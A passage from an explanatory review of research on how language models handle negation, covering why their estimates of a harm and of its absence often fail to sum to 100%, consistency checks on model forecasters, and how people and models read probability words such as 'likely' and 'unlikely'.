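2. In the middle layers, most of all around layer 14 in Llama, attention carries a combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model picks its next token. For "not gas" this combined meaning favoured the word "solid", for "not in Asia" it favoured "America", and for "not near the ocean" it favoured "inland".
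3. The same attention components weakly push down the denied concept. When the prompt ruled out Europe, they lowered the scores of "Europeans" and related words.
4. MLPs in later layers turn the combined meaning into candidate answers. After "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source", one component raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe".

To see which words the attention components made more likely, the researchers converted the components' output directly into words from the model's vocabulary. They then used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether any of the top ten words fitted the negated phrase. It found at least one that did in more than 80% of the examples, and in more than 30% it found words related to the denied concept among those the components made less likely. The matches peaked at layer 14, and switching off attention around that layer also reduced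 accuracy on negated prompts the most. Luck would not explain that overlap, though it could account for some of the matches, since the search covered the top ten words at each of nine layers.

Construction looks a lot like the replacing method that some of Wason's participants described, and it has the same weakness. "Solid" leaves out liquids, which also aren't gases. This doesn't matter when the task is to name one thing that isn't a gas, but it could matter when the task is to estimate the probability that something isn't a gas. A model that considered only solids would give too low a figure. None of these prompts asked for a probability, so this last point is a guess.

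### Asking for anything but Madrid

Base models with 7 billion parameters differ greatly from the assistants that people use. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested six open models trained to follow instructions and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing tests, which gave 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". The questions covered general knowledge, invented worlds described in the prompt, and pictures.

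Each model answered the ordinary and negated questions separately. When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, the researchers checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. The open models ranged from 37.4% for Gemma 3 27B to 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models made this error less often. The rate fell from 60.9% at 4 billion parameters to 52.6% at 12 billion and 37.4% at 27 billion.

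When the models' answers changed, the new answer was almost always of the right kind, such as a different city in place of a city or a different colour in place of a colour. However, the models often still gave the one answer that the question ruled out.

On average across the six open models, the higher the token probabilities of the original answer, the more often the model repeated that answer when it should have avoided it. The strength of this link varied between models. Higher confidence might have been expected to help, since a model that gives Madrid a high probability has a clear answer to avoid.

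Models also repeated the original answer more often when it was their most common answer to negated questions of that type. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when a question rules out some other capital may wrongly give the same answer when the question rules out Paris. However, part of this link may result from how the researchers measured it. They identified the most common answer from the answers to the negated questions, including the repeats. If a model repeats "footballer" for one footballer after another, those repeats make "footballer" its most common answer.

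Yoon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's internal mechanism for negation still operated when the model repeated its original answer, but more weakly. One attention head normally helps to retrieve that answer by attending to words such as "Spain". The share of the head's attention on those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself.

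Zhou and colleagues attribute the model's errors to a separate shortcut that overrides negation, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too small. Neither explanation is complete. Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on selected MLP components in cases where the model had repeated its answer, and the model still repeated it in 58.6% of them. In both experiments, though, the "not" had shifted the model in the right direction, but not far enough.

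Yoon and colleagues propose a fix that enlarges the shift "not" causes in the model's internal scores. Suppose "Madrid" scores 6 points higher than "Paris" after the ordinary question and 2 points higher after the negated one, a shift of 4 points. The method increases the shift to, say, 9 points, so that "Paris" leads by 3, and trains the model to reproduce the new scores. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the larger the new answer's lead has to be. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

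Training Gemma 3 12B this way on questions from one of the six tests raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58.1% to 96.6% on fresh questions from that test, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five tests. Accuracy on the ordinary questions and scores on general ability tests hardly changed. Standard fine-tuning on example answers changed about as many answers, but mostly by teaching the model a few stock replies. When the ruled-out answer was one of the answers the model was most likely to give, standard fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

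### Who asks what is not the capital of Spain?

The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" is strange because almost anything is a correct answer, including Paris and things that aren't cities. Someone who received it in a message might sensibly assume a typing error and reply "Madrid".

Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, and discarded about 17% of them. They did not require the questions to be natural, and told the model checking them not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation. Nieuwland and Kuperberg's results suggest that this matters, because people also handle a "not" worse when it serves no purpose. Yoon and colleagues compare models with published accounts of how people process negation, but they didn't put the same questions to people, so we can't tell how many of the repeated answers are failures to process the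 "not" and how many are reasonable guesses about what the asker meant.

Oddness can't be the whole explanation for the failures in this section. Nobody would mistake "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" for a typo, and the base models still often preferred "frog". But when negation has an obvious purpose, even a small model can handle it very well. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models a statement such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether the claim "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false or could not be determined. Qwen3-8B was almost perfect whether "not" appeared in the statement, the claim, both or neither. It was still right 98.9% of the time with two irrelevant statements added as distractions.

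Four of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tested did less well, scoring below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events and the right answer was "cannot be determined". For example, knowing that John did not visit PlaceA doesn't tell us whether he visited PlaceB. A model that makes this mistake could also misread a safety report, for instance by treating the absence of burns as information about allergies.

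This task differs from the Madrid questions in what the model has to produce. Doan and colleagues gave the model a claim to judge, whereas Yoon and colleagues asked it to come up with an answer, which favored the most familiar one. "How likely is the product not to injure the buyer?" also contains the claim, so in that respect it is closer to the task that Qwen3-8B did well.

### "Unsafe" and "not safe"

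All of the model experiments so far used a separate negative word or a contraction, not a negative prefix or suffix as in "unsafe" or "harmless". In September 2026, Tan and Blanco found in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* that extra training on words such as "unable" and "uncomfortable" improved models' handling of negation more than extra training on "not" did. This might suggest that a negative prefix or suffix is harder to overlook than a "not".

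Researchers collected 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia, covering 214 negative expressions, and trained models to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negative. They then tested the models with reading-comprehension questions about passages with negation. RoBERTa, an older model, answered 54.1% of the questions correctly without this training, 68.0% after training on negative prefixes and suffixes, and 65.2% after training on single words such as "not". Part of the difference between the two types of training could have come from variety, since the examples contained 167 different words with a negative prefix or suffix and only 36 single-word negatives. But training on prefixes and suffixes still gave better results on this test when the researchers used six expressions of each type, with equally many examples of each.

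The gains were much smaller in newer models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rose from 58.9% to 59.6%, which could easily be chance. On some other tests, training on phrases such as "no longer" worked better.

This finding is about what to train on, and it doesn't mean that models understand "unsafe" better than "not safe". Before the extra training, most of the models did worse on questions about prefixes and suffixes than on questions about single words. RoBERTa got 51.3% of the prefix and suffix questions right and 57.2% of the single-word questions, and the larger Llama got 56.4% and 60.5%. Tan and Blanco suggest that the training helped because the models were weak on prefixes and suffixes. The two sets of questions also came from different passages, so comparing them is little guide to how models handle a matched pair such as "incorrect" and "not correct". These results don't support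 rewriting "not safe" as "unsafe" in a prompt and expecting a better answer.

### From naming a city to stating a probability

A model that ignored the "not" completely would give 4% as both the chance of injury and the chance of no injury. The evidence from the Madrid and frog questions makes some version of this mistake plausible, but it doesn't show how common it is, because probability questions differ from those questions in important ways.

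The biggest difference is that flipping works for probabilities. A model can't work out from "Madrid" which other city to name, but if it estimates a 4% chance of injury, it can subtract that from 100% to get a 96% chance of no injury. Its only remaining difficulty is to arrive at 4% again in a fresh conversation. A model that replaces "not injured" with a narrower idea, such as "perfectly fine", would tend to state too low a probability of no harm, which would make the complement gap negative.

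Whether a model flips the probability for a negated question may depend on whether it can write before it answers. A model uses the same number of layers, and the same ones, to process a negated question as a plain one. People can spend longer on a difficult sentence, but a model that has to reply immediately with a number can't. If it can reason in writing first, it can write "the chance of injury is about 4%" and then subtract that from 100%. Fischler and colleagues' account of human readers has the same order of steps. Writing first may also help explain why the mismatch in Zhu, Yan and Griffiths's dice questions almost disappeared when the model could reason before answering, although their prompt also showed it both events.

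The Madrid test would also need a different scoring rule for probabilities. Yoon and colleagues count a changed answer as a success, which makes sense for capitals, but the probabilities of injury and no injury should add up to 100%. A model that says 4% for injury should say 96% for no injury, and a model that says 50% should repeat its answer. Under the current rule, a model that says 4% and then 60% would pass even though its answers are badly inconsistent, while a model that says 50% both times would fail even though its answers are coherent. The proposed training has the same limitation, because it pushes the model away from its original answer without specifying what the new answer should be.

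Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, propose using the model only to give the positive claim a probability, *p*. When there is a "not", a separate rule outside the network changes *p* to 1 − *p*. They report that this raised accuracy by 13% on one test of inference with negation and by 91% on another.

Asher and Bhar also give a proof about the probabilities that a language model assigns to sentences. A model spreads its probability over every string of text that it might produce. "The product injures the buyer" and "the product does not injure the buyer" each get some, and all the other possible strings share the rest, so the probabilities of the two sentences must sum to less than 1, however good the model is. They conclude that a model whose assertions follow these probabilities is bound to be incoherent. However, the proof is about the probability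 of writing a sentence, not the probabilities that a model states, so it doesn't rule out coherent answers such as "4%" in one conversation and "96%" in the other.

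## Do the estimates for harm and for no harm add up to 100%?

The two estimates usually add up to 100% when a model can see its first answer while giving the second. They often don't when it answers the two questions in separate conversations. In one experiment with separate conversations, GPT-4o's totals differed from 100% by more than 10 percentage points on most pairs of questions. Some errors push the total above or below 100%, but some serious ones leave it at exactly 100%, so checking the total doesn't catch every error.

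### What each error does to the total

Let *p* be the underlying probability of harm. If nothing distorts the answers, *h* = *p* and *s* = 1 − *p*, so the total is 1. In the examples below, *p* is 5%.

Random mistakes needn't change the average total of the two estimates. Costello and Watts (2014) proposed that people estimate a probability by recalling similar cases and counting them, with some random mistakes. Suppose 5% of the cleaning products someone recalls were harmful, and they mistake one in ten harmful products for harmless and one in ten harmless products for harmful. On average they will count 14% as harmful (nine-tenths of the 5% that were, plus a tenth of the 95% that weren't) and 86% as harmless. Their estimate of harm is almost three times the correct 5%, but the two estimates still add up to 100%, because each mistake moves a product from one count to the other.

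Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, favour a rival theory, the Bayesian sampler, as an account of how models behave. On this theory, people recall *N* cases and combine them with a prior expectation centred on 50%, whose strength is β. Their average estimate of harm is

(*Np* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

If *N* is 10 and β is 1, the person in effect adds one imaginary harmful product and one imaginary harmless one to the ten they recalled. Their average estimates are 12.5% for harm and 87.5% for no harm, which again sum to 100%.

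As in Imel and Qi's example, the two estimates add up to 100% only on average. If the person recalls ten new cases for each question, more than half of their pairs of estimates don't add up to 100%, and each of those is off by at least 8 points.

For the shifts to cancel, the prior must also be centred on 50%. If both answers instead move a tenth of the way towards 70%, the estimates become 11.5% and 92.5%, and the total rises to 104%. The total rises or falls depending on whether the answers move towards a number above or below 50%.

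Overlooking the "not" changes the total too. Suppose a model overlooks it one time in twenty and otherwise answers perfectly. Nineteen times it gives no harm 95%, and once it gives 5%, so its average is 90.5% and the average total is 95.5%. In general, if the model overlooks the "not" in a share *m* of conversations,

*h* + *s* = *p* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) + *mp* = 1 − *m*(1 − 2*p*)

An agreement bias raises the model's estimate for whatever claim the question contains. If the harm and no-harm estimates would otherwise total 1, adding *b* to each makes the total 1 + 2*b*. A rejection bias that subtracts *b* from each lowers the total to 1 − 2*b*.

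Finally, a model may overestimate the probability of harm by the same amount under both wordings. If the correct probability is 5% and the model overestimates it by 10 points, it answers 15% for harm and 85% for no harm, which add up to 100%. The total is also 100% if the model underestimates harm equally under both wordings.

| Error, when the underlying risk is 5% | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
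| None | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreading one recalled case in ten | 14% | 86% | 100% |
| Overlooking "not" one time in twenty | 5% | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| Agreement bias of 3 points | 8% | 98% | 106% |
| Rejection bias of 3 points | 2% | 92% | 94% |
| Overrating harm by 10 points under both wordings | 15% | 85% | 100% |

The cleaning product's answers of 4% and 90% total 94%. If each answer came from a single conversation, an overlooked "not" can't explain them, because it would have produced 4% twice. If they were averages over many conversations, they could come from either a model that overlooked the "not" about one time in fifteen or a rejection bias of 3 points. The true estimate of harm would be 4% under the first explanation and 7% under the second.

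Researchers could tell these two errors apart by including harms that are likely to happen. When *p* is above 50%, overlooking the "not" makes the total too high, while a rejection bias still makes it too low, except where an answer reaches 0%. The individual answers would also help, since an overlooked "not" causes a few large misses and a bias causes many small ones. Most of the experiments below report only the size of the miss, which leaves out this information.

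### How people do

The best-known theory of how people judge such pairs is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994. It holds that people weigh the evidence for each description, and that the judged probability of one is its weight divided by the sum of both weights. If the evidence for injury has a weight of 1 and the evidence for no injury has a weight of 19, the judged probability of injury is 1/20, or 5%. The probability of no injury is divided by the same sum, so it is 19/20, or 95%, and the two must add up to 100%.

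*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that in research on people, estimates for an event and its negation generally add up to 100% when the question states the negation explicitly and the task is transparent. It also lists exceptions, including work by Macchi and colleagues (1999) and experiments that left the negation implicit.

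Their own human data contain a large exception. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked people how likely Joe Biden was to win a particular state and how likely Donald Trump was. One of the two was practically certain to win, so the answers should have added up to 100%. For the 553 people whose answers Imannezhad and colleagues analysed, the totals were off by 25 percentage points on average. The participants answered both questions in the same block, so they could have noticed the mismatch.

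The participants did even worse on pairs of states. Two states can go to two candidates in four ways, so the four probabilities should sum to 100%, but their totals were off by an average of 125 percentage points.

None of these questions contained a "not", and the instructions asked for quick first impressions, so the results don't contradict the claim that people do well when the negation is explicit. But they show that people can give badly incoherent estimates even without negative wording, and that human performance is a low standard for models on some versions of this task.

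### GPT-5 with its earlier answers in view

Imannezhad and colleagues then put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 in 553 sessions. At the start of each session, they told the model to answer as a person of a given age, sex, education and home state, matched to one of the participants. For single states, the sums of GPT-5's estimates differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points.

In Ohio, which Trump won, GPT-5 rated Trump's chances about 36 points above Biden's on average. The gap would have been 100 points if GPT-5 had just repeated the election result from its training data.

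But GPT-5 could make these estimates add up to 100% by subtraction. To imitate human memory, the researchers kept the seven most recent questions and answers in the model's context. Each session opened with the six questions about single states, so when GPT-5 was asked about Biden's chances in Ohio after Trump's, its estimate for Trump was always still in the context.

GPT-5 was less reliable when it couldn't get the answer by subtracting from 100%. The probability that Biden wins both Ohio and Michigan can't be higher than the probability that he wins Ohio, but 18.8% of GPT-5's answers about such combinations broke this rule, compared with 58.5% of people's answers. However, the sum of GPT-5's four probabilities for a pair of states differed from 100% by only 0.1 percentage points on average, even though the questions came in random order within each block and the model may no longer have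 been able to see some of its earlier answers. The model was doing more than copying, but we can't tell from the experiment how it would have answered without seeing any earlier answers.

### One question per conversation

Several experiments show this, though mostly with older models. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, with each judgment made independently. They found that the models' errors on longer sums followed much the same pattern as people's, but they didn't report the total for an event and its negation.

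The Bayesian sampler predicts that pattern. Suppose the chance of a rash is 5% and the chance of a burn without a rash is 3%, so the chance of a rash or burn is 8%. With the same ten recalled cases and the same prior as before, the average estimates are 12.5%, 10.8% and 15%. The first two add up to 23.3%, which is more than the third. The prior inflates each small probability separately, so a risk assessment that adds up estimates for different types of harm will give a higher figure than a single estimate for harm in general. The estimates for harm and no harm would still sum to 100%, so checking that total would not reveal the problem.

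Freedman and Toni tested directly whether the probabilities that models give to a claim and its negation add up to 100%. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of statements, each made up of a claim whose truth is uncertain and its negation, and checked them by hand. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Seven models then rated each statement in a separate prompt. The table shows, for three of these models, how often the total differed from 100% by more than a given amount.

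| Model | More than 5 points | More than 10 points | More than 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 59% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 53% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 94% | 91% |

Chance explains only part of this. The researchers averaged five answers to each question, which removes much of the random variation. For the two GPT models, they also avoided random sampling by averaging the five numbers each model was most likely to write, weighted by their token probabilities. GPT-4o's totals were still more than 10 points away from 100% on 58% of pairs. Asking the models to think step by step made little difference.

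The prompt's wording may have contributed. It asked for the model's "confidence that the statement is correct", and if Klecha is right about "certain", confidence in a claim and in its negation can both be low. The prompt also encouraged moderate probabilities when the model wasn't sure. If a model took "moderate" to mean 60% or 70%, both answers would move towards a number above 50%, and the total would be too high. Freedman and Toni don't report whether the totals were above or below 100%, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

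Questions about future events avoid some of this ambiguity because they ask for a probability and state what counts as a yes. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking whether forecasters' answers are consistent with each other, because mismatched answers reveal an error before the outcome is known.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a larger test from real forecasting sites and news articles, and asked every question separately. Their measure of a mismatch is the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market that opens at the model's prices and adjusts them as the trader bets. For an event and its negation, it is

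−2 log( √(*h*(1 − *s*)) + √((1 − *h*)*s*) )

A pair of answers fails if its score is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where a few points make a bigger difference. For example, the cleaning product's 4% and 90% score about 0.015 and fail, while 50% and 44% score about 0.004 and pass, although both pairs add up to 94%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of pairs from news articles.

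### The same questions, together and apart

GPT-5's near-perfect score and o1-mini's poor one come from experiments that differ in the model, the questions and the text in the model's context. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) varied only the context. They asked three models the same questions about future events, either in separate conversations or one after another in a single conversation.

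The test included ten pairs of questions about an event and its negation, plus twenty sets of questions whose answers probability theory links in other ways. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, their answers broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered a whole set in one conversation, failures fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules, but that nothing carries over between conversations to make the models do so.

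Some of the events were harms. One was a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 1, 2026. The two questions about it differed only by the word "NOT", written in capitals. These are the answers from separate conversations.

| Model | Blockade | No blockade | Total | Risk implied by the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 88% | 123% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 80% | 95% | 20% |
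| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 90% | 110% | 10% |

Gemini's answer about a blockade implied almost three times the risk that its answer about no blockade did. With Gemma, the negative question produced the higher risk. The three rows can't establish which wording generally produces higher risks, because Filbry and colleagues list them as examples of failures, and each figure is a single answer that would probably change if they asked again.

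They count any total other than exactly 100% as a failure, so estimates of 50% and 51% would fail. Also, one of the ten pairs is not a true pair of opposites. One question is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027, and the other is whether he will still hold the job on January 1. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no, so a total below 100% would be correct. Neither problem affects the comparison much, since the questions and the strict standard were the same in both settings.

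### Is the "not" to blame?

To tell whether the negative wording is responsible, we need to know how much the answers change when a question is reworded without adding a "not". Both forecasting experiments included this comparison.

Paleka and colleagues asked o1-mini pairs of questions with the same meaning, which should get equal answers. The model failed this test about as often as it failed the negation test.

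| Source of the questions | Event and its negation | Same event, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting sites | 58% failed | 56% failed |
| News articles | 52% failed | 53% failed |

The comparison is fair because the two measures use the same formula once we convert the answer to the negated question into the risk it implies. The first column isn't clearly higher, which suggests that "not" isn't a special problem for o1-mini.

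In Filbry and colleagues' examples, models gave different probabilities for two wordings of a question, neither of which contains a negative. Gemini gave a 3% chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures" in the same period. Gemma answered 20% and 10%.

So a total far from 100% doesn't show that the model mishandled the "not". The model's estimate may just be unstable, so that any new wording would have moved it. Negation could still add a smaller, steady bias in one direction, which failure rates would not reveal. In Li, He and Li's experiment, for example, the average total was 5.4 points above 100%. A bias of 2.7 points per answer, either towards agreement or towards high numbers, would produce that surplus, but it would be much smaller than the typical miss of 12.2 points.

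Unstable estimates are a problem for a safety assessment, whatever the cause. If rewording a question can triple the estimated risk, avoiding the word "not" won't make the estimate reliable.

### Separate conversations can still agree

Andrews and Sarkar found that models can answer the two questions coherently without seeing both, although the results so far might suggest otherwise. Using a new session for each question, they gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked either how likely the next return was to fall in a certain range or how likely it was that the return "does not fall" there.

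They report the largest profit per dollar staked that a Dutch book could guarantee across 14 such events. To compare this with the other experiments, we can convert it into a complement gap. They count a ticket that pays $1 as a $1 stake. The two tickets on the cleaning product guarantee a profit of 6 cents, or 3 cents per dollar staked, which is half the 6-point gap. Adding more events to the set can raise the largest guaranteed profit but never lower it, so the average complement gap can be at most twice the average profit they report.

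For GPT-OSS-120B, the average profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar, so its estimates for an event and its opposite missed 100% by at most 0.4 points on average. That is much closer than GPT-4o or o1-mini came, even though GPT-OSS-120B was never given the two questions together. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2's average profit was about 20 cents per dollar, so its estimates could have missed 100% by as much as 40 points on average. However, some or all of that profit may have come from other inconsistencies among the 14 events.

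One likely reason GPT-OSS-120B did well is that the prompt contained most of the information it needed. Two sessions can reach the same estimate from the same 60 numbers, but they have much less to go on when they must guess the chance of a blockade, so their estimates are more likely to differ. The model also gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time. When Andrews and Sarkar added a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range, the profit fell further. But telling the model to do the counting itself raised the profit considerably, perhaps because it sometimes miscounted.

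Adding context made the estimates less consistent. Naming the company raised the profit, and adding a news headline raised it by much more. Some irrelevant remarks also raised it, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The biggest increases came when the user expressed optimism about the stock and when the user reported a gut feeling of "around 70%". If the model moves every answer part of the way towards 70%, the totals should be too high, as in the earlier example, but Andrews and Sarkar report only the profits, not whether the totals were too high or too low.

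A product safety file resembles the headlines more than the bare numbers. It contains complaints, marketing claims and expert opinions, and people may add their own hunches when they ask about it. GPT-OSS-120B's low figure came from clean data and a precise question, so the model would probably do worse with a product safety file.

### Why a question's style could matter

Some of the mismatch between conversations may come from how models learn. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that a model can predict text perfectly and still contradict itself when the style of a question changes.

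In a simple example, half of all writers warn that a product is harmful, and the other half say that it isn't. Those who warn write in an anxious style 55% of the time, and the others do so 45% of the time. After an anxious opening, a perfect predictor of text should give "harmful" a probability of 55%, because 55% of anxious texts come from writers who warn. After a calm opening, it should give "harmful" 45%. Both are correct predictions about text, but the product is the same in both cases. If these probabilities were used as prices for a bet that pays $1 if the product is harmful, a trader could buy the bet at 45 cents, sell it at 55 and keep 10 cents whether or not the product is harmful.

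Suppose that "How likely is it to injure someone?" resembles the anxious texts and "How likely is it not to injure anyone?" resembles the calm ones. The model would give 55% for injury and 55% for no injury, a total of 110%. More training text wouldn't correct this, because the model has already learned what it can from the text.

This resembles the argument that a speaker's choice of words reveals information, and it moves the total in the same direction. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who wrote a text, but a user's style is not evidence about the product, and a model trained only to predict text never learns the difference.

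The proof concerns a model trained only to predict text, but companies train their assistants further before releasing them. It is also an assumption that questions about harm and no harm resemble different kinds of text. Dragonevskiy's experiments, on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, used the probability of the token "yes" rather than a number stated by the model. In these experiments, bets on negated questions and on different formats of the same question gave guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar.

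### What a total of 100% is worth

If the two estimates don't add up to 100%, that is a fault even if nobody bets on them. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better no matter what happens.

Each answer's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In the cleaning product example, the closest pair to 4% and 90% that adds up to 100% is 7% and 93%.

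| Outcome | Penalty for 4% and 90% | Penalty for 7% and 93% |
|---|---|---|
| The user is injured | 1.7316 | 1.7298 |
| The user is not injured | 0.0116 | 0.0098 |

The matching pair scores better by 0.0018 whether or not anyone is injured. But this improvement is guaranteed only for the two answers taken together. On the injury question alone, 4% scores better than 7% if nobody is injured. And if the true risk is 30%, both pairs are poor forecasts, and the improvement is tiny compared with the remaining error.

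Evidence on whether coherent models are also accurate is mixed. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the more coherent models strongly tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Paleka and colleagues looked at negation separately. Models with smaller mismatches tended to be more accurate on questions from forecasting sites (correlation 0.60) but less accurate on questions from news articles (−0.36). When they adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more coherent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

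Training a model to be coherent can make its estimates less useful. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an adversary that searched for profitable bets, which cut the adversary's profit from negated questions about a hundredfold. But in half of the runs, the model achieved this by giving uninformative answers. Also rewarding accuracy during training prevented this in the small models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the profit also fell almost to zero, but most of the model's probabilities had moved close to 0% or 100%. Such estimates can be coherent and still wrong. If a model puts the risk of injury at 0% and the chance of no injury at 100%, the two add up to 100% even for a product that burns people.

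## What "likely" and "unlikely" mean in numbers

Models often describe a risk in words and leave the reader to work out a number. A safety assessment might say that a product is "unlikely to cause harm" or that it is "likely to cause no harm". These phrases imply the same risk only if the percentages readers assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 100. In most studies they don't, and how far the total is from 100 depends on who is reading and whether the words appear in a sentence. Probability words also affect readers in a way that has little to do with the number they imply.

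### Two phrases for about 30%

People take both "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" to mean a probability of about 30–35%, but the two phrases can lead to different advice. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) asked people whether they would recommend a new and controversial migraine treatment to an invented patient. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help recommended it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. Among people who saw only a number, 58% recommended it.

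Teigen calls the difference between the phrases directionality, which is the same thing as phrase polarity. One way to find a phrase's direction is to ask people to explain why it applies. People mention a tennis player's strengths when asked why the player has "a chance" of winning, but the opponent's strengths when asked why the win is "uncertain". Even for low-probability phrases, such as "a risk" or "a slight possibility", people mostly give reasons why the event would happen. Another test is to add "very", which raises the probability conveyed by "likely" but lowers the probability conveyed by "unlikely".

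A phrase's direction is separate from whether the news is good or bad. "A high risk of death" points towards death, and "it is unlikely that you are infected" points away from infection, though a patient would rather hear the second. For a cleaning product with a 4% risk of injury, a model could write "there is a small risk of injury" or "injury is very unlikely". The first phrase will probably make a reader think about how the product could hurt someone, and the second about why it won't.

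Percentages aren't completely neutral either. In his 2022 review, Teigen reports that people who finished the sentence "The team has a 30% chance of success, because …" gave reasons for success about as often as reasons against it. When the outcome was bad, people mostly gave reasons why it would happen, even at lower percentages.

The direction of a phrase, positive or negative, also affects how people combine opinions. If two financial analysts both say that a stock is "rather likely" to be profitable, people conclude that a profit is "quite likely". If both say that a rise is "not completely certain", people think the combined chance is lower than either analyst suggested. A product file with several expert opinions could therefore leave different impressions depending on whether the experts use positive or negative phrases.

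Reacting to a phrase's direction isn't necessarily irrational. Speakers tend to call a 60% chance "probable" if they have just raised it from 30%, and "not certain" if they have just lowered it from 90%. Listeners can therefore infer something about the trend from the phrase, much as patients can infer something about what is normal from whether a doctor gives survival or death rates.

### Why "likely" and "unlikely" total 85

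Psychologists also asked what number each word stands for. In an early study, *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (1967), Lichtenstein and Newman asked 188 people about 41 words and phrases. The average answer was 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely". These add up to 90%, but they would add up to 100% if the two phrases were exact opposites.

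*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found a rule that roughly describes the mismatch between "likely" and "unlikely". Adding "very" or a negative prefix such as "un-" makes a phrase half as far from the nearest end of the scale as the original word was. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below 100%, then "unlikely" should mean 15%, so the two words total 85% rather than 100%.

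The rule also puts "very likely" at 85%, which is 15 points below 100, and "very unlikely" at half of 15, or 7.5%, for a total of 92.5%. In general, if "likely" means *L* percent, the rule puts "unlikely" at (100 − *L*)/2 percent, so the two total 50 + *L*/2 percent. That total is below 100% unless "likely" means 100%.

So in these studies "unlikely" is farther from 50% than "likely" is. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, studied 18 expressions and also found that positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for phrases with the word "chance".

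### The same words put to models

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-4 and 123 people assigned to 17 expressions. The medians were the same for "almost certain" and "highly likely", but differed by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" changed by 40 points when the researchers switched from English to Chinese. This may be because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

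The 96-point total for "likely" and "unlikely" comes from the larger test, which Petridis and colleagues ran with 19 models. They gave each model one expression at a time and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that an event described by that expression will happen. Each model answered ten times per expression. The researchers specified in the prompt that higher numbers mean more likely, because some models had used the scale backwards in early trials.

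Taken together, the models rank the 11 expressions in the same order as people do. The researchers took their human figures from Mosteller and Youtz. Four pairs of opposites can be compared.

| Pair | Total for people | Average total for models | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 2.9 |
| Improbable / probable | 84 | 91.3 | 6.9 |
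| Unlikely / likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

The human totals for the "likely" pairs are almost exactly what the halving rule predicts. The models' totals are closer to 100 than the human totals on every pair, but they vary between models. If the models' totals for the pair "unlikely" and "likely" follow a bell curve, about four of the 19 models have a total above 100.

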